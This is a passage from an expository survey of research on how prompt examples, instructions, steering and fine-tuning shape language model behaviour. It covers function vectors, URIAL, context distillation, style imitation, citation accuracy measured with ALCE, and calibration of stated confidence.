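In 2023, Todd and colleagues, and separately Hendel and colleagues, found that a model also forms a compact representation of the task itself. Todd and colleagues called theirs a function vector. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, describe how to extract one:

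1. Run the model on many prompts that contain ten examples of the task, keeping only those where it gets the answer right. Record the output of every attention head at the last token of the prompt, and average it over the prompts.
2. Spoil the prompts by shuffling the sample answers, so that Japan might go with Santiago.
3. Run the model on a spoiled prompt again, but replace the output of one head with its average from step 1. The head's score is the rise in the probability of the correct answer.
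4. Do this for every head, average the scores over many tasks, and pick the 20 heads with the highest scores. The function vector for a task is the sum of their average outputs on that task.
5. Add the vector to the model's internal numbers about a third of the way through its layers, while it processes a prompt with no useful examples. If the model now answers "Cairo" to "Egypt", the vector has supplied the task.

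In symbols, the score in step 3 is

CIE(a) = P(y | spoiled prompt, a := ā) − P(y | spoiled prompt)

where y is the first token of the correct answer, a is the head's own output and ā is the average that replaces it. "CIE" is short for causal indirect effect. The procedure therefore shows more than a correlation, because changing the head's output changes the answer.

The shuffling in step 2 lowers accuracy far more than random labels did in the experiments by Min and colleagues. The post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85% accuracy across about 50 tasks with ten correct examples, and 18% with shuffled ones. These tasks don't offer a short list of possible answers, so the model depends on how inputs and answers are paired to infer the task. In that respect, these tasks are more like examples of conduct than sentiment labeling is.

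Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with the heads behind function vectors in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. They disabled a head by replacing its output with its average output over many tasks. Disabling the heads behind function vectors made the models, especially the larger ones, much worse at using examples. In models with over a billion weights, disabling induction heads did about as little damage as disabling heads at random, as long as the researchers spared the few heads that did both jobs. Those shared heads were the only reason that disabling induction heads had seemed to do some harm.

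Earlier work pointed to induction heads because it used a different measure. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, rather than how often it answers correctly after a few examples. Induction heads matter more than function-vector heads for that earlier measure. The two kinds of head seem to be related. In the seven models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but none changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning to copy helps models learn the more abstract skill.

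However, a function vector depends on the prompt's format as well as the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted vectors for seven relations, such as "opposite of", from prompts in different formats. For the same relation, vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal, meaning they had almost nothing in common. Vectors from prompts of the same type were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 (1 means they point in exactly the same direction).

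In one test, Opiełka and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model three examples of opposites, then two of translation into French, and then the word "salty". Without intervention, the model leaned towards the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. Adding a function vector for opposites taken from English examples raised that probability by 56 percentage points. The vector from French examples of opposites instead made the beginnings of French words more likely, and the one from multiple-choice examples mostly made an opening bracket more likely. Vectors from a different set of attention heads carried the relation with much less of the format. They raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format the examples used, but their effects were generally weaker than those of a function vector from a matching format.

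So a model seems to pick up both the task and the look of the examples. If a developer writes sample questions as tidy, one-line test items, they may help less when users write long, rambling messages, though none of these studies tested that.

### Examples as a temporary change to the weights

Another line of theory compares learning from examples with training. An attention head computes two lists of numbers, kᵢ and vᵢ, from each earlier token i, and a list q from the current token. In a simplified version of attention, it adds up the vᵢ, each multiplied by how well kᵢ matches q. If a layer with weights W would otherwise turn q into Wq, the total is

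Wq + Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (W + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

The right-hand side is the output of a layer with slightly different weights. For this one prompt, the examples have the same effect as adding Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ to W. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, changes such a layer's weights by a sum of the same form, with one term per training example.

The survey *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) cites Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), who argued that language models implicitly perform gradient descent when they learn from a prompt. *AutoElicit* mentions experiments in which models that learn from examples made predictions closely matching those of predictors trained by gradient descent. But the algebra omits the softmax, the step in real attention that turns the matches into shares that add up to one. It also doesn't show that the vᵢ contain the corrections that training would make. The gradient-descent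 account is compatible with the Bayesian one, since a model could carry out something like a Bayesian update by changing its effective weights.

### Examples and steering

Adding a function vector to a model is a form of activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal state as it runs. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that examples and steering both change the model's degree of belief in a concept. Examples do this by supplying evidence, and steering does it by changing how probable the concept is before any evidence comes in.

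Their experiments bear more directly on a model's conduct than tests with capital cities do. They showed the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B various statements and asked it to answer yes or no to whether it would say each one. The prompt contained up to 128 examples, all answered as one character would answer them. The main tests used five characters that post-training normally suppresses, some unpleasant and some merely gloomy. To steer the model, they used the difference between its average internal activity on two contrasting sets of prompts.

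If c is the character, N the number of examples and m the strength of the steering, their model is

log [P(c) / P(not c)] = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

The number b is the model's starting inclination, and a, γ and α are fitted to the data. The formula predicted the model's probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.98. It also predicted the number of examples at which the new character became more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar for traits closer to the model's usual character, such as an interest in music, and for a task with rearranged sentiment labels.

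The two advisers follow this formula with b = −log 9, γ = log 4 and α = 0, and the cautious one becomes more likely after 1.6 examples, between the first and the second. A positive α means that each further example counts for less. If α were 0.5, the change would take 2.5 examples. This discount matters much more when the starting inclination is strong. If the cautious adviser began with a probability of one in a thousand, the change would take five examples with α = 0 and about 25 with α = 0.5. These values of α are invented, but they show why three examples might be more than enough to change one behaviour and have little effect on another.

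The formula also implies an S-shaped curve, which is what Bigelow and colleagues found. Extra examples seem to do nothing at first, then the behaviour changes quickly and levels off. A developer who tries two examples, sees no effect and gives up may have stopped just short of the change. Likewise, a chatbot could follow its instructions through many conversation turns that contradict them, then drop them within a few more.

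These results may not extend to whole replies, because every answer was a single word. The formula also describes averages over many prompts, and its steep discount on later examples is an addition to the simple Bayesian account. The three models with successful results had 7 to 9 billion weights, and steering had no clear effect on some others, including Phi-4-mini. Steering can also be less selective than the formula suggests. In *Stories in Space* (2026), pushing a model towards sadness also affected its belief in anger. If examples work through the same internal beliefs, a set meant to make the model sound sympathetic could also shift related traits.

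### Do instructions and examples work through the same parts?

Davidson and colleagues extended function vectors to instructions. They used about 50 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, a country's capital or the first item in a list. They had a large model write many instructions for each task and kept the five that worked best. Their uninformative prompts replaced shuffled examples with strings of unrelated tokens, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. The rest of the procedure stayed the same.

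When the prompt had neither examples nor instructions, adding the vector for an instruction raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Vectors from examples did even better, but in a different test, which used shuffled examples. Mostly different attention heads scored highest for instructions and for examples, which suggests that the two don't lead to the same internal representation. Of the top 20 heads for each, 7 were the same in the Llama models with 3 billion weights and only 4 in those with 8 billion, in both base and post-trained versions.

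The overlap is small, but about ten times what chance would give. The 3-billion-weight model has 672 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share 0.6 heads on average. For the larger model the figure is 0.4. The overlap fits the conclusion of Davidson and colleagues that the mechanisms are different but partly shared. They also found that heads picked out with instructions were fairly useful for building a vector from examples, while heads picked out with examples were less useful for building one from instructions. The effect of examples was concentrated in a few powerful heads, and that of instructions was spread more thinly across heads.

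Adding both vectors at once gave higher accuracy than adding either alone in three of the four main models, but not in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where the chosen layer suited the method poorly. This may support the common practice of putting both instructions and examples in a prompt, though adding two vectors is also a stronger intervention than adding one. When the researchers added the same vector twice, it did about as well as adding both in some models and tests. Part of the benefit therefore came from strength alone, and the experiment doesn't show how much came from the two vectors carrying different information. The advantage of adding two different vectors was clearer when each was used in the kind of prompt it hadn't come from.

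Post-training mainly affected how models responded to instructions. The table shows average accuracy on the tasks with ordinary prompts and no added vectors. Each prompt contained either ten examples or one of the five best instructions.

| Model | Ten examples, base | Ten examples, post-trained | Instruction, base | Instruction, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 74% | 80% | 58% | 77% |
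| Llama 3.2 3B | 75% | 79% | 71% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 85% | 77% | 85% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73% | 77% | 82% | 84% |

In the oldest of these models, ten examples beat an instruction by 16 points before post-training and by 3 points after. In the newer post-trained models, a good instruction did at least as well as ten examples.

The Allen Institute for AI released a version of its open model OLMo 2 from each stage of training, which made it possible to compare the stages. Vectors from examples worked at every stage, while vectors from instructions became more effective after supervised fine-tuning on sample replies and again after training on preferences. A final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference. In three base models, an instruction vector taken from the post-trained version raised accuracy nearly to the level it reached in the post-trained version. In the Llama 3.2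 models, it had no effect or slightly lowered accuracy. The response to examples thus seems to come largely from learning to predict text, with post-training adding another mechanism for instructions. *The Geometry of Prompting* gives some independent support, reporting that prompting methods with similar results work through distinct internal representations.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found more overlap between instructions and examples than earlier work did. They looked for attention heads whose output, translated into words, describes the task. For a prompt about opposites, such a head yields words like "opposite" and "reverse". On average, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and for examples. This doesn't contradict Davidson and colleagues, who selected heads by their effect on the answer.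 Yang and colleagues used a looser test, counting a head if one of its ten most likely words described the task in at least 10% of the prompts. Copying the shared heads' activity from one style of prompt into prompts that didn't specify the task helped the model perform it. The heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

The strength of this signal may explain why prompts with the same meaning can work so differently. Prompts that led to right answers activated the heads more strongly than prompts that failed, and boosting the heads corrected some of the failures. Adding examples also strengthened the signal, which is consistent with the idea that examples act as accumulating evidence.

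Yang and colleagues also observed the effect of an ambiguous example inside a model. Their prompt paired Siri with Apple and the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, then gave the Bluesmobile, the car from *The Blues Brothers*. North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country of origin, and the model answered "America" instead of the intended answer, Dodge, the car's maker. Examples like the missile weakened the attention heads for "maker" and strengthened those for "country". AmbiBench showed from models' answers that such examples leave two rules possible, and Yang and colleagues could see both rules inside the model at once.

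Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks that map one word or short phrase to another, often scored on a single token, whereas tact and suitable caution depend on the whole reply. None of these studies reports a function vector for asking a good clarifying question, so applying their findings to tone or caution is an inference. Yang and colleagues say their results may not hold for tasks that a few words can't define. Their closest test to a choice of manner used a model that was writing code in JavaScript. When they moderately boosted the heads for "Python", the model switched to Python 90% of the time. When they boosted them too much, it just repeated the word "Python".

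## Can a few examples set tone, structure and citation?

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic got base models to act as chat assistants by putting 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's first message (Askell, Bai and colleagues, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*). The assistant in these conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate, and the models, the largest of which had 52 billion weights, mostly continued in the same manner. Two of the researchers had written the conversations quickly, before they had any tests to tune them on.

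None of the conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. The researchers wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse reply. The larger models chose the better reply more often with the prompt than without it, including on questions about harmlessness. The prompt also made toxic text less common. As with the cautious adviser, the prompt seems to have led to behaviour that no example showed, though in this case the behaviour was desirable.

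When crowdworkers compared replies, a prompt with one sample conversation seemed to work less well than a prompt with fourteen. They never judged a model with no sample conversations, because a base model would hardly have kept to a chat format without them. The prompt also made small models worse at writing code, while the two largest improved.

Askell and colleagues expected prompting to have limits. A model that imitates an honest assistant may only seem honest. For example, it might imply that it can book a flight when it can't. The same worry applies to citations, since a model can write one without consulting any source.

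### Making the examples permanent

A prompt of 4,600 words takes up room in the context window and uses computing time. Developers can instead fine-tune the model on the sample conversations, but this teaches it something different. Askell and colleagues give the example of a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list doesn't predict 64 straight away, though it soon predicts the next numbers if someone starts counting.

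Their solution was context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were present. It makes this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

C is the sample conversations and X is ordinary text from a large collection. The original model, p₀, predicts text with the conversations in its prompt, and the model in training, p_θ, predicts it without them. D_KL measures how far apart their predictions are and is zero when they match. On many tests the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one, but crowdworkers preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time.

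Lin, Ravichander and colleagues note in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) that Anthropic later used a similar prompt and context distillation in training an assistant with human feedback. So the way a post-trained model usually answers may come partly from examples like these.

### Three restyled answers

Lin and colleagues wanted to know how close a base model could get to a post-trained one without further training. Their method, URIAL, is a 1,011-token prompt with a few rules and three examples. The example questions are about the best way to torture a friend who stole some money, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the common types of renewable energy. The first answer is a refusal that expresses sympathy and suggests reporting the theft. The other two open with a greeting and give a numbered list with a short heading for each item.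 The researchers restyled the example answers to match ChatGPT and GPT-4 because they had noticed that people like the way those models write.

They tested the prompt on 1,000 requests. GPT-4 graded the replies to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and engagement. ChatGPT graded the safety of the replies to the other 200, which were harmful or tried to provoke harmful replies. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7b.

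| Set-up | Helpfulness | Engagement | Safety | Words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 3.05 | 3.09 | 1.57 | 162 |
| Base model, plain examples | 3.32 | 3.23 | 1.97 | 87 |
| Base model, rules and three restyled examples | 4.22 | 4.65 | 4.29 | 200 |
| Base model, rules and eight restyled examples | 4.08 | 4.61 | 4.97 | 179 |
| Post-trained version | 4.10 | 4.70 | 5.00 | 247 |

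Plain examples made the replies much shorter and only slightly better. With the restyled examples, the base model matched the post-trained version on helpfulness and nearly matched it on engagement. Going from three examples to eight raised safety from 4.29 to 4.97, while helpfulness fell from 4.22 to 4.08. The five added examples covered mathematics, coding, poetry, a procedure and safety, so we can't tell whether the model became safer because it had more examples or because it had another example about safety.

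The URIAL prompt contains written rules as well as examples, so the rise in safety from 1.97 to 4.29 may not be the effect of style alone. The rules tell the model to be helpful, respectful and honest, forbid harmful content, and allow it to decline controversial topics. One of the three examples also shows a refusal, but a result for the larger Llama-2-70b suggests that this example wasn't essential. With the rules and only the renewable energy example, that model scored 4.88 on safety, against 1.50 with neither. The renewable energy example contains no refusal, so the improvement must have come mostly from the rules or from the general character of the assistant in the example.

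The grading is another reason for caution, because the researchers modelled the sample answers on ChatGPT and GPT-4 and then used the same two models as graders. Human judges agreed with the models' preferences 87.8% of the time, so the scores aren't just a quirk of the graders. Still, a high score shows only that the model adopted a style many people like, not that examples could give it any style a developer might want.

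The choice of examples made little difference on another base model, Mistral-7b, where a different set of three restyled examples had an average score of 4.64, compared with 4.63 for the original set.

### How little post-training seems to change

To explain why so few examples were enough, Lin and colleagues compared post-trained models with their base versions token by token. They had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chosen token. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The rest were mostly words that set a tone or introduce a warning, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "Remember". The models differed most near the start of an answer.

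Lin and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, while the knowledge comes from the base model. That would explain why a few examples of the style can have much of the same effect as post-training.

The percentages understate the difference, though. The base model was always given the post-trained model's answer up to that point, so its own earlier tokens never determined the direction of the answer. A 250-token reply would contain about 20 tokens that the base model ranked below third, and a single "cannot" near the beginning can turn an answer into a refusal. The first few tokens also determine whether a reply answers the user or asks for clarification.

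### Trouble with the second question

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, where a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades each reply out of ten. With the URIAL prompt, the base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on first questions but only 5.04 on follow-ups. The post-trained GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03. Smaller models with URIAL were also weaker on follow-ups.

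All three URIAL examples end after one exchange, which may explain the weaker answers to follow-up questions. When the researchers added a follow-up question and answer to each example, Llama-3.1-8B's score on follow-up questions rose from 5.31 to 6.44, though Mistral-7B-v0.2's rose only from 5.55 to 5.68. Adding more single-exchange examples made follow-up answers worse than using no examples, while fine-tuning the models on the same exchanges improved them. So models seem to copy the shape of examples more literally from a prompt than from training. If the pharmacy's sample answer ends by asking which cold remedy the customer has, the example should probably also include the customer's reply and the advice that follows.

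Part of URIAL's success came from the settings used to pick tokens. Lin and colleagues always picked the most probable token and penalized repeated ones. With those settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions without examples and 7.00 with the URIAL prompt. The score without examples depended much more on these settings, whereas a post-trained model did well under nearly all of them.

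Zhao and colleagues also tried every combination of the three examples with and without the written rules. More examples led to better first answers, and the rules made little difference. This helps separate the effect of the examples from that of the rules, but only for helpfulness, because MT-Bench doesn't measure how models respond to harmful requests, where the rules would matter most.

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues bears on whether sample answers have to be right. Min and colleagues had found that random labels did little harm in classification. Zhao's group scrambled whole answers instead, with these results for Llama-3.1-8B on first questions.

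| Contents of the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| No examples | 6.25 |
| Three questions with their own answers | 6.95 |
| The answers without the questions | 6.83 |
| The questions without the answers | 4.48 |
| Each answer under the wrong question | 5.69 |
| Answers taken from a different kind of task | 3.73 |

The sample answers alone produced nearly all of the improvement, which makes sense if they mainly contribute style. But pairing them with the wrong questions gave worse results than using no examples, and adding more mismatched pairs made the results worse still. The score was 2.13 with six mismatched pairs, compared with 7.81 with six correct ones. Mismatched pairs in effect show the model an assistant that ignores the question. That is a much bigger fault than a small factual error in an otherwise sensible answer, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm such an error would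 do.

### Imitating one person's style

The experiments so far gave an assistant's manner to models that had none. Developers now usually start with a post-trained model, which already has a manner they may want to replace. Tests of whether a model can imitate a particular writer show that this is hard.

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models five samples of a person's writing and a neutral summary of another of that person's texts, and asked them to write the full text in the person's style. The samples came from 400 ordinary writers. The researchers used software trained to judge whether two texts have the same author. The table shows how often it matched GPT-4o's version to the original.

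| Type of writing | No samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93% | 95% |
| Emails | 85% | 96% |
| Forum posts | 57% | 64% |
| Blogs | 8% | 19% |

Samples helped with every type of writing. The high scores for news are weak evidence of matching style, because GPT-4o scored 93% without any samples of the journalist's work. Journalists tend to have their own subjects, and the summary reveals the subject. The gain from adding samples is more informative. It was about 11 percentage points for emails and blogs and 2 for news. Even with samples, the blogs were rarely convincing. Varying the number of samples from two to ten made very little difference.

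*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) compared sample posts with a written description of the writer's style. Qwen 3 with 32 billion weights wrote blog posts for 50 bloggers, and an authorship model called LUAR scored how similar they were to each blogger's real posts. The average score was 0.484 with no information about the blogger, 0.502 with the description alone, and 0.508 with five sample posts and an instruction to match them. Real posts by the same blogger averaged 0.756 and real posts by two different bloggers 0.626, so the imitations were, on average, less similar to their target's posts than another blogger's posts were.

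The samples and descriptions had some effect. When Sawant compared the imitations only with each other, LUAR was good at identifying which ones had the same target, though shared subject matter may have helped. The model seems to have varied its style, but only within a narrow range of its own.

A language model acting as judge gave more favorable results. It found 54% of a blogger's listed traits in posts written from a description, compared with 43% in the blogger's real posts. The judge had listed what it found distinctive in sample posts, much as Qwen had done to write the description. Developers who let a model grade tone against a checklist could be misled in the same way.

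Stronger models have the same difficulty. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave three product reviews by one person to six models from late 2025 and asked for a review of something else. They chose 100 reviewers with a very consistent style, which should have made the task easier. An imitation succeeded if its LUAR similarity to the samples was as high as is usual for texts by the same person. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. The success rate was 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 32.5% for Gemini 3 Pro.

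Gemini did so well partly by copying. Under the simpler of two prompts, its reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples. Comparing each reviewer's two sets of real reviews gave only 58 matches. Gemini still produced 690 matches under the other prompt, which described the style in more detail and included a strong warning against copying.

Both studies rely on LUAR, so they aren't independent evidence that models can't abandon their own style. But Wang and colleagues used other software and also found that models imitated informal writing poorly. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports that GPT-4o failed to evade these methods when it rewrote one author's texts in the language of another.

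Samples may still carry details that a description leaves out. In *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026), Patel, Kini and colleagues had three models describe a user's style under 28 headings, such as hedging and sentence length. Writing from the description instead of the samples gave worse results in all 27 comparisons. The best method, drafting from the samples and then revising with the description, beat a standard prompt with samples in 25 of the 27, by about 10% on average. Using only the samples, but telling the model to work out the writer's habits before drafting, did almost as well. The measures here count words and phrases shared with the user's actual text, which may be why samples had a clearer advantage than in Sawant's test.

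Fine-tuning can go further than prompting. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports that GPT-4o wrote rather safe and polite prose when it had only a prompt. After it was fine-tuned on an author's complete works, expert readers often preferred its imitations to those of trained human writers. Such fine-tuning takes far more text than a prompt holds. In a similar comparison in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), fine-tuning used on average 583 times as many tokens as prompting.

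Examples can set a calm, brief style more easily than they can reproduce one person's distinctive voice. Length, layout and politeness are easy to see in an example, and the URIAL results suggest that a model will pick them up. When a model does seem to reproduce a voice, it may partly be copying sentences from the examples. That could be dangerous in the pharmacy chatbot. If it copied "Some cold remedies already contain paracetamol" from its example into a reply about ibuprofen, the reply would have the right tone but warn about the wrong drug.

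### The habit of citing and the accuracy of citations

Examples can easily show where a citation goes and what it looks like. But a writer who cites a source also claims that it supports the sentence. The standard test of both format and support is ALCE, which Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. A search program finds passages of about 100 words that may answer a question, and the model has to write an answer that cites them. The usual prompt contains an instruction, two examples with cited answers, and the real question with five passages.

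ALCE scores the citations in two ways. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that do some work. For a statement s with a set of cited passages C, a separate model supplies φ(C, s), which is 1 if the passages support the statement and 0 if they don't. Then

recall(s) = 1 if C isn't empty and φ(C, s) = 1, and otherwise 0

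A citation c gets a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and c isn't irrelevant. It is irrelevant if it fails to support the statement alone and the others manage without it:

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot writes two sentences. The first says that some cold remedies contain ibuprofen and cites passage A, which confirms it, and passage B, which is about sore throats. The second says that paracetamol is safe to take with ibuprofen and cites passage C, which only gives the dose of paracetamol. The first sentence has a recall of 1 and the second has a recall of 0, so the reply's recall is 1/2. Only one of the three citations, passage A, counts as good, so the reply's precision is 1/3. The second sentence is true, but a reader couldn't confirm it from passage C.

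Gao and colleagues varied the number of examples they gave the early 2023 version of ChatGPT and got these results on ambiguous factual questions. The last column is the share of the expected short answers that appeared in the reply.

| Examples in the prompt | Citation recall | Citation precision | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 73.4% | 41.9% |
| 1 | 74.6% | 73.2% | 39.8% |
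| 2 | 73.6% | 72.5% | 40.4% |

ChatGPT cited its sources when instructed to, even without examples. Adding one example raised citation recall by about five points, and a second added nothing. Neither example improved citation precision or the answers themselves. With two examples in the prompt, replacing a short instruction with a fuller one raised citation recall by four points, about as much as the first example had.

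Examples were not enough to make a weaker base model cite accurately. With two examples in the prompt, LLaMA-13B had a citation recall of 10.6% and a precision of 15.4%. It could copy facts from the passages, but it often cited the wrong passage or none. Vicuna-13B, a post-trained version of the same model, had a recall of 51.1% and a precision of 50.1% in the same set-up. Post-training made a far larger difference here than examples did for ChatGPT.

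A reply's citations can also be much better or worse than its answer. Gao and colleagues tested replies that just copied the first two sentences of the top search result and cited it. Citation recall and precision were both 98.7%, but the replies contained only 18.9% of the expected answers. They also had ChatGPT answer from memory and then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. These replies contained 38.3% of the expected answers, almost as many as with the usual method, but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 26.7%. Such a reply looks well sourced because every sentence has a citation, but most of the citations don't support it. Even full support shows only that a statement agrees with the cited passage, which may be wrong.

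If a sample answer ends with "Source: NHS", the model may learn to add those words to any answer, particularly if it hasn't been given any NHS pages. It seems safer to include the source passage in the example, so that it shows where the claim came from, and to add a second example in which no passage supports an answer and the reply cites nothing.

Checking citations after writing helped more than adding examples did. When ChatGPT wrote four answers and a program kept the one with the highest citation recall, recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8%. This overstates the gain, because the program chose answers by the same score used to measure the improvement. Human judges rated a smaller sample and found a rise from 74.7% to 79.3%.

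Later work with open models suggests that the advantage of fine-tuning over examples has narrowed with newer models. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) compares the two methods, with a citation-refining step in both cases. For Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, citation recall was 28.3% with examples and 48.3% with fine-tuning. For Llama 3 with 8 billion, it was 42.9% and 48.7%. Fine-tuning still gave Llama 3 better precision, at 65.2% against 55.4% with examples.

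Scoring has become stricter since ALCE appeared. According to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), some researchers now use language models to judge whether sources support an answer, and one method scores each claim within a sentence separately. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights had a recall of 61.4% and a precision of 58.1% on ALCE. That model dates from 2024, and today's leading systems may well do much better. The more lasting result is that one model can write the reply in the right tone while another finds its sources. A model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned just to add citations to the larger model's finished answers, had a lower recall, 54.8%, but a higher precision, 65.9%.

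## Can examples make a model say when it is unsure, or ask first?

Sample answers can easily show a model how to hedge, but a hedge is useful only when the answer is uncertain. If a chatbot adds "I'm not certain" to every reply, users will learn to ignore the phrase. A model that hedges more after seeing examples may have become better at identifying uncertain answers, or it may only be copying the wording.

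An unsure model can answer and state its confidence, abstain (decline to answer for lack of grounds), or ask the user a question. The best choice depends on what is missing. If the pharmacy's chatbot isn't sure it has the maximum dose of a decongestant right, stating its confidence warns the user to check. If nobody knows the answer, the chatbot should decline to give one. If the user hasn't said which cold remedy they have, the chatbot can ask. High confidence doesn't help in that last case, because the chatbot can be 99% sure that paracetamol is safe with ibuprofen and still not know whether the user means paracetamol.

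### How to score a stated confidence

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers usually sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compute the calibration error:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here N is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, acc(m) is the share of those that are right, and conf(m) is their average confidence. The Brier score instead takes each answer separately and averages the squared gap between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

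Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both measures. A model that always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25.

Suppose a chatbot answers five questions. It states 90% confidence in three answers, of which two are right, and 60% in the other two, of which one is right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 23 percentage points for the first group and 10 for the second, so the calibration error is 3/5 × 0.233 + 2/5 × 0.1 = 0.18. If we instead score each answer as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, the squared gaps between confidence and score are 0.01, 0.01, 0.81, 0.16 and 0.36, which average 0.27. More than half of that comes from the one wrong answer given with 90% confidence.

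The table compares this chatbot, A, with two others that give the same five answers but state different confidences. The last column shows the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

| Chatbot | Confidence in the three right answers | Confidence in the two wrong answers | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
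|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, 90%, 60% | 90%, 60% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| B | 60% each | 60% each | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| C | 90% each | 20% each | 0.14 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Chatbot B has a calibration error of zero, but its users can't tell which answers to doubt. Chatbot C gives lower confidence for both of its wrong answers, but its calibration error is only slightly better than A's. A prompt can therefore reduce an overconfident model's calibration error just by getting it to state lower confidence. A higher AUROC is better evidence that the model has learned to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score reflects both kinds of improvement.

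### Examples that state a confidence

*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) provides early evidence that examples could teach calibration. Each example contained an arithmetic question, GPT-3's own answer and a confidence. In one, the question was 7 less than 58, and the correct answer, 51, had a confidence of 44%. Another had the wrong answer 2352 for 247 less than 4,895, with a confidence of 0%. The percentages were GPT-3's measured success rates on questions of the same type, so even a correct answer could have a low confidence.

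The examples covered addition, subtraction and similar tasks. The test questions involved multiplication and division, or had several right answers, such as naming any prime number below a limit. With only a few examples, GPT-3's confidence was clearly miscalibrated. Calibration began to improve at 25 examples, and at 50 it was nearly as good as that of a version fine-tuned on more than 2,500.

There are three reasons to discount this result. First, the fine-tuned version used as the standard was better than a fixed confidence chosen on the training questions when questions had several right answers (a Brier score of 0.220 against 0.341, where lower is better), but slightly worse on multiplication and division (0.155 against 0.153). Second, the researchers drew new examples for every test question because GPT-3 tended to copy the most recent example when the set was fixed, and a system prompt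 normally contains a fixed set. Third, they used a weighted average of GPT-3's five most probable next tokens instead of the number it would have written.

To test whether GPT-3 could detect its own uncertainty, Lin, Hilton and Evans compared a fine-tuned version with a simple formula that predicted difficulty from the number of digits, the operation and the number format. GPT-3 did clearly better on multiplication and division (0.127 against 0.177, where lower is better) but only slightly better on questions with several answers (0.290 against 0.297). This version expressed its confidence with one of five labels, and random names such as "john" and "sam" worked slightly better than words from "lowest" to "highest". So GPT-3 didn't need the ordinary meaning of the confidence words, and could learn which label went with which kind of question.

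The researchers argue that 50 examples cover too few kinds of question to teach GPT-3 a new sense of difficulty, so it must already have had one. That is plausible, but recognising a hard type of question is easier than doubting a particular answer. The confidence given in each example was the success rate for a whole type of question, so GPT-3 could have done fairly well just by recognising which types were hard.

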